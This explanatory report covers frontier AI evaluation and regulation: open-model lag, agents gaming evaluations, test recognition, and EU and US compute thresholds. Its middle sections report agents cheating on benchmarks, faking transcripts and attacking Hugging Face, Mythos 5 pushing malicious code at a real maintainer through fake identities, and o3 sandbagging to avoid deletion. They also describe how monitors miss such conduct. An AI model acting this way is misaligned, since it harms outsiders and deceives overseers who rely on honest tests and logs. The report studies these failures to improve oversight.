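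A five-month lag gives defenders little time. If they get access to the closed model one month after its release and need three months to find and repair the flaws, they finish a month before the lag ends. If the lag falls to three months, they finish a month late. Restricting access is meant to give defenders time, but they lose some of it if the restriction also keeps them out. According to Axios, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests.

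Restricting access to a closed model can lengthen the lag if rivals rely heavily on distilling its outputs, but how much they do is disputed. If they would have reached the same ability anyway, the restriction only delays misuse by other people until the rivals reach it.

It is also unclear how much harm follows when the time runs out. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes this as an argument against banning open models, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave, but a month is short, and attackers seldom announce which model they used. Defenders can use the open model too, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

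The measured lag may be too long for planning, since it mostly describes open-weight models as their developers released them. If a capable group needed three months of retraining to bring GLM-5.2 up to the level of a model released two months after Opus 4.6, it would gain nothing, because GLM-5.3 arrived just as soon. If the group needed only a week, the real lag would be about two months shorter than the published one. Governments could retrain one of these models themselves to find out how long it takes.

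## Agents that exploited or recognised their evaluations

A model can distort its own test even if nobody has altered the model. An agent may complete a task in a way the tester didn't intend, such as by looking up the answer. It may recognise the test, as Volkswagen's software did, and behave differently than in ordinary use. It may also act on people and computers outside the test.

A tester doesn't need to prove intent in any of these cases. A looked-up answer spoils a measurement even if the instructions allowed searching. Training alone can make a model behave better in tests than in use. An attack on a bystander does the same damage whether or not the agent thought the bystander was part of the exercise. Only sandbagging requires intent, because it means doing badly on purpose. Intent matters more to people who have to predict the model's later behaviour or retrain it.

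### Cheating

CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. On a page that NIST published in late 2025, it counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the solution breaks no written rule, and whether or not the model understood that it was unwelcome. Cheating matters to CAISI because it makes scores less reliable as predictions of performance. A bug-fixing test, for example, should measure how well an agent repairs faults that nobody has fixed yet. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of this kind, found agents looking up later versions of the code they had to fix. Such agents may be much less useful on new faults. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

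CAISI collected other examples. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw models alter the scoring code or obtain the answer used to check their work. Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, found them looking up benchmark answers with search tools. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The drop is a rough measure of cheating, because the block also removed material models could have used honestly, and other websites may have held the same answers.

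Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more cleanly by building impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The rate is probably lower on ordinary tasks, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat. But models also cheat on tests that weren't designed to be impossible. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

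A tester who finds that an agent cheated on some tasks has to close the loophole and run those tasks again to correct the score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Counting those 15 as failures gives 45%, but the agent might have solved some of them legitimately without the loophole, so its real success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 60%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

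In July 2026, agents that were trying to cheat on a benchmark attacked a company outside the test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw offered no way in.

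Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks.

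The agents could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read the transcripts of their runs to check that they had used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version did not do. Because of this mistaken belief, they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer and cared less about stealing answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

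OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check for cheating, but they cheated anyway, and the expectation gave them a reason to hide it. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent faked part of the record. The fakes METR noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

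OpenAI limited the investigation's scope and access. METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. It did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not query the prototype, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but it acknowledges weighing the risk that such a report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. It stands by its conclusions. OpenAI has said it will tighten the safeguards on its research model, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

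### The UK test that reached real people

Later the same month, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

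No agent broke out of its test environment. The institute had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

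UK AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents to avoid contacting outsiders, because it had not thought the instruction necessary. It had also judged internet access an acceptable risk with older models and was slow to revisit that judgment.

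Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents involved different failures. OpenAI's agents escaped their containment, while UK AISI's agents had internet access by design. Martin sees the common failure as a lack of anyone monitoring the agents.

The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and staff must now justify it each time. In August the institute was also building finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, according to UK AISI's *Investigating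 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

### Whether Mythos 5 took its target for a simulation

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated person. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether it would for UK AISI. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

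After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope when asked separately, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A lack of information therefore does not explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The team found many invalid arguments of this kind, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is some evidence of a bias towards finishing the task, though not of a wish to hurt anyone.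 The team could not establish the cause because it lacked the necessary information about the model's training.

The team also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. In each, the model had a cyber challenge with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

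| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

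GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring. If GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult, it might go ahead where the attack is easier, or a more capable successor might.

### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training rather than from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about this.

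There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites these figures and describes a case of sandbagging. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that contained a hidden note about deleting models that scored well. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted a failing set. This shows that o3 could sandbag when it had an obvious reason to, but not how often it would on an ordinary test.

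To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers have to vary only that recognition. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers did this by editing o3's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. With Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common.

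So recognising a test changes what some models do, though the size of the effect in newer models is still uncertain. Recognition may not always make a model look better. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to behave well, but one that concludes only that its target isn't real may be more likely to attack. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Its 32% figure could therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although its instructions didn't permit the attacks in a simulation either.

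A simple calculation shows how far recognition could distort a result. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share s of runs, misbehaves at rate r in those runs and at rate u in the others. The measured rate is then

m = s × r + (1 − s) × u.

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test, r is zero and

u = m / (1 − s).

If the measured rate is 2% and s = 0.8, the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. A tester who counted only the runs in which the model mentioned a test would set s at 2.3% and get about 2.05%, barely above the measured rate. The 10% figure is pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test may not always act on that knowledge.

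The formula can't correct a score of zero, but a zero is also weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. If a model never attacks in 100 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its attack rate is about 3%. If it recognised the test in 80 of those runs, only the other 20 provide much evidence of how it behaves when unobserved, and the bound rises to about 14%.

This affects capability tests less, since a genuine success still gives a lower bound on the model's ability. A conduct test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes as a much harder scientific problem.

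### Reading transcripts

Reading what agents write and do is the most obvious remedy, and it has worked. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

The volume of text makes such incidents hard to investigate. METR used about $400,000 worth of computation to investigate the Hugging Face incident, or roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, although some of that went on the message board and on experiments. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they often found unreliable.

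A search can also miss whole sets of transcripts. After learning that its models might have reached the internet during cyber tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which models had entered real outside systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of 481 million transcripts, in which an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. This search found nothing else as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI has looked back through about 40,000 of its own transcripts.

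A reviewer who finds the right transcript may still misjudge it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Reviewers should therefore compare an agent's actions with the permitted scope before they read its explanation. The record of those actions can also be false, as the 7% of faked transcripts show, so testers need a second log that the agent cannot access.

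### Realistic and private tasks

Testers can also make a test harder to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making test environments resemble real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. A plausible story is not enough to disguise a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite some countermeasures, an agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

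Private tasks keep answers off the internet. They can also keep the scoring method from agents, and in the ExploitGym case the agents had drawn the wrong conclusion from a published paper. But fewer outsiders can check private tasks for errors, and even ExploitGym, which was public, contained impossible tasks. Before a test, people should confirm that they can solve each task by the intended route. This takes expert time, but that is a small burden compared with an incident.

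There is also a limit to how realistic cyber tests can be, because practice networks are partly simulated. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may therefore be right.

### Stronger isolation

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. The case for restrictions is now strong, but testing an agent without internet access may understate what it could do for a criminal who gives it that access. A sealed network may also look more like a test to the agent. Testers could run the same task with and without a list of approved websites and see how much the score changes.

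Isolation protects outsiders but doesn't make a score valid, since an agent can still cheat inside its environment. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI. Evaluators therefore need a monitor that can stop a run, even in a test that supposedly has no way out, though it will sometimes interrupt agents that are doing nothing wrong.

### Access to model internals

A model's internal signals may reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal activity found unspoken recognition 6.5% of the time. Another Anthropic method found signs of recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. These methods produce different rates, and nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised to check them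 against. Suppressing the signals allows a more direct comparison, but it may alter other behaviour.

Apollo Research wants outside testers to have a model's unedited reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, permission to train it further, and access to its internal signals. If a developer can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside testers to be able to do so too. Apollo runs such tests itself, so it has an interest in getting this access, but it could not have run its o3 experiment without permission to edit the model's reasoning. Developers have to protect their trade secrets and the model's parameters, so the work would need secure facilities, and somebody has to decide which outsiders may use them.

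Governments can do a lot with less access. UK AISI's team had the full written reasoning of all eight models. The team edited an ordinary text summary, which exposed the gap between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did.

### Observation after release

O'Brien recommends closer monitoring after release, when models do real work instead of testers' imitations of it. NIST has found broad agreement that such monitoring is necessary, but the methods are still immature. Monitoring finds a problem only once the model is in use, possibly after someone has been harmed, and it doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that people run privately. Monitoring that began at public release would also have missed the July incidents, because OpenAI's prototype was for internal research and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. Developers therefore also have to monitor their own use of unreleased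 models.

Some models write that they are in a simulation even during real use, so real use doesn't completely remove the problem of recognition. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that its situation isn't real.

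## Compute thresholds: deciding which models are tested

Before a government can test a closed model, it has to learn that the model exists and get access to it. The EU and three US states decide which developers owe them information mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds a fixed threshold has additional duties. The threshold is public, so developers can design models to stay below it, though most ways of doing so are also ordinary good engineering.

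### Counting the operations

For most language models, two figures are enough for a rough estimate. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the usual formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

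Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula counts only these active parameters, because the others do no work on that token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is

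6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations and California's is 10²⁶. Llama is at almost four times the EU threshold but well under California's, and DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of only those used for each token, would wrongly give about 6 × 10²⁵ and place it above Llama. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V3 did at least as well as Llama on most tests, with less than a tenth of the training computation.

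A developer can also calculate compute with the Commission's other formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved half their peak speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An inspector may prefer this method because data centres keep records of which chips ran and for how long.

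The simpler formula also leaves out some computation. Developers often have a model generate many answers and then train it only on the best. Under the guidelines, a developer that keeps such data private has to count the computation for the discarded answers too. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model is trained on one in ten of the answers it generates, each token it is trained on takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times the 6 that the formula gives.

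The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. The margin hardly matters for a model at 10²⁷, but it gives a developer near the threshold some room to choose assumptions that keep its estimate below it.

### Which models are above the lines

No complete public list of models above the compute thresholds exists, because the developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their parameter and token counts. Epoch AI identified candidates above 10²⁵ partly by looking for models whose benchmark scores matched those of the weakest models known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4 from 2023. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10²⁶ as of February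 2025. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring puts the number at a handful in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Spending gives a better idea of which models these are. A chip like the one in the Commission's example performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at half its peak speed, so 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $112 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. About 1% of that spending would have paid for enough computation to take a model past 10²⁶ operations. Claude Fable 5.2 very probably exceeds both thresholds, as does GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI is similar in size to Anthropic.

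It is harder to tell whether Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro exceed a compute threshold. Anyone can count their parameters, but outsiders have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. The models' strong test results don't settle the question either, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

### The rules and their status

| Law | Training compute | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
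|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish information and report incidents, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
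| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Similar, plus yearly audits for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve their chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

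A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The developer must supply the evidence and keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides, and it cannot cite its safeguards as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

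The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but so far it hasn't. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

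The three US state laws share a definition. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute counted towards the 10²⁶ threshold includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's technology department must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed the newest of the three laws on 6 July 2026.

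New York's law first had a wider definition. It covered models above 10²⁶ operations whose computation cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators then replaced the cost test and the distillation rule with the revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

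### Firms that modify somebody else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and admits that few modifications currently meet it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

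New York's law appears to leave such firms out unless they cross the full threshold themselves. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computation of its own to meet the definition. If a firm uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model that took its first developer 2 × 10²⁶, the modification is 35% of the original. The EU rule therefore covers the firm, but the firm's own total is below New York's threshold of 10²⁶.

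The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit for modifications, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original model took 10²⁷ operations, the EU's relative limit is 3.3 × 10²⁶, eleven times the limit in *SB 1047*. The Commission defends a relative limit on the ground that the same additional data takes more computation on a larger model. That treats developers fairly, but it permits larger modifications as the most powerful models grow.

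The modifications that worried OpenAI in its worst-case study fall well below both kinds of limit. OpenAI imagined an adversary with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. At $2 a chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 9 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's fallback limit. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200 takes at most around 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of 10²⁵. People who plan to misuse a model would be unlikely to notify the Commission even if they exceeded a limit.

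### The case for starting with compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate how much a model will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders can in principle verify the amount. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without a separate rule for each.

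Compute is also fairly hard to dispute. If a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, each can find experts to support its position, and the dispute may continue until after the model is no longer sold. A disagreement about chip-hours has a factual answer. The private-data rule and the 30% margin leave some room for argument, but much less than a judgment about weapons does.

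Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to trigger notification and further scrutiny, and the evaluations that follow to determine which safety measures a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes compute thresholds, which identify models for a closer look, from capability thresholds, which trigger additional safety measures, and says that neither can replace the other.

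The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing. She called fixed limits "shortsighted" and expected them to fail, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' limited purpose and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply works well for models above the threshold, where a crude filter means some paperwork and testing for the developer, but less well for models below it, which may get no closer look at all. In the EU, the Commission can correct such a mistake by designating the model. The three state laws have no equivalent, so Hooker's objection applies much more strongly to them.

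### How capable models end up below the line

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They kept DeepSeek-V3 below the EU's compute threshold, though its developer was not necessarily trying to stay under it. US export rules restricted the developer's access to chips, which was reason enough to use less computation.

It is hard to say how quickly this happens. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running models, so it doesn't show that the training compute needed for the same score is falling at the same rate.

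Training compute and the price of using a model can change independently. A model with P parameters trained on D tokens and a smaller one with P/10 parameters trained on 10 × D tokens both need 6 × P × D operations of training, but the smaller model costs a tenth as much to run. If the smaller model needs even more data to match the larger one's score, it takes more compute to train than the larger model but still costs less to use. Cheaper chips, better serving software and lower profit margins also reduce the price of an answer without changing training compute.

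Prices also fall at very different rates on different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that token prices at constant performance may be falling anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

The difference affects how long a threshold stays useful. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with only 10²⁵ operations after about 2.1 years. If it fell 13-fold a year, this would take about eleven months. To update its threshold sensibly, a government needs to know how fast training compute for a given ability is falling, which it could estimate from the compute reports that developers must already submit.

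Computation during use can also make a model more capable, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed, but it adds nothing to the model's training total. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, a run of 100 million tokens takes very roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, about two millionths of its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes duties based on computation during use. This omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

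*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. That is sound advice for a test but would be awkward in a threshold, because users decide how much inference compute to buy after the model is on sale, so a developer can't report the amount in advance. It seems better to leave the threshold as it is and give the model a large token budget in the test.

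A developer can get around the threshold more directly by distilling a stronger model. Under the EU guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the stronger model. It does have to count the computation used to generate the new model's private training data, but this adds little. If the stronger model uses 500 billion active parameters and generates 100 billion tokens, the extra computation is about 2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 10²³ operations, or 1% of the EU threshold. A rival that buys the outputs of a closed model doesn't know that model's size, so it can only guess how much computation to count.

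New York's original rule would have closed part of this gap. At $2 a chip-hour, its $5 million threshold equals about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could have reached distilled models well below the EU's threshold. But a regulator would have had to prove that the developer distilled a frontier model, and officials still disagree about how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models. Dropping the rule made the law easier to apply, but it also lets a developer with a distilled copy of a covered model avoid the law's duties.

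Pistillo and Villalobos add two more techniques, reusing components of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. The Commission has addressed some of these techniques. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from existing parameters, must include the computation used to train them. The Commission also counts later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so splitting a run into stages doesn't reduce the total. Pistillo and Villalobos still defend compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to decide which models deserve attention.

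Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses efficient models with dangerous skills and covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold. Raising it reduces paperwork but leaves more of the efficient models untested.

### Revenue, spending, users and measured ability

Revenue is easy to check, because large companies already have accountants and auditors. A firm can't evade the state laws' revenue test by moving a model to a subsidiary, since affiliates count. But the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing firm may release a dangerous model before it qualifies as large. A firm that gives its model's parameters away may never have much revenue.

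New York's law requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and only they can be fined under the law for failing to publish or report. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 10²⁷ operations therefore has few duties and faces none of these fines if it breaks them. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of their own law that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

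A threshold based on training cost is a better guide to the model than the firm's revenue, but it goes out of date as computation gets cheaper. At $2 a chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost $112 million, just enough to meet the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the original New York law. If the price fell by a fifth, the same training would cost $90 million and neither law would cover the model, though it would be just as dangerous.

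The EU AI Act's criteria for designating a model include its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The number of users is a sensible measure of how many ordinary customers a fault could harm, but it is a poor guide to misuse, because one capable group is enough for a serious attack and nobody can count the private copies of an open-weight model.

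A model's measured ability is the criterion closest to what governments care about, and a classified US benchmark applies it to cyber risk. But a government can't use a thorough test to decide which models to test thoroughly. It would have to start with a simpler test, and a developer that knew that test could train its model to do badly on the parts that measure dangerous abilities.

Public benchmark scores partly avoid this problem. Developers advertise high scores to win customers, so they have a reason not to hide a model's general ability. The Commission could copy Epoch AI's method and ask for information from any developer whose model scores as well as the weakest model above the compute threshold. It would find efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 with very little effort, but would miss models that developers keep for themselves and models with poor general scores and one dangerous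 speciality.

How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. If a model must meet two tests, such as compute and cost, the second can only remove models from the list, whereas it can add models the first missed if meeting either test is enough. The state laws use revenue to limit which developers have heavier duties, so the revenue test doesn't catch capable models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The EU can add models to its list by designating them, but only if the Commission notices them. For governments worried about missing a dangerous model, the best approach is probably to cover models that meet either a compute or a public benchmark threshold, then quickly review them and exempt those that turn out to be harmless.

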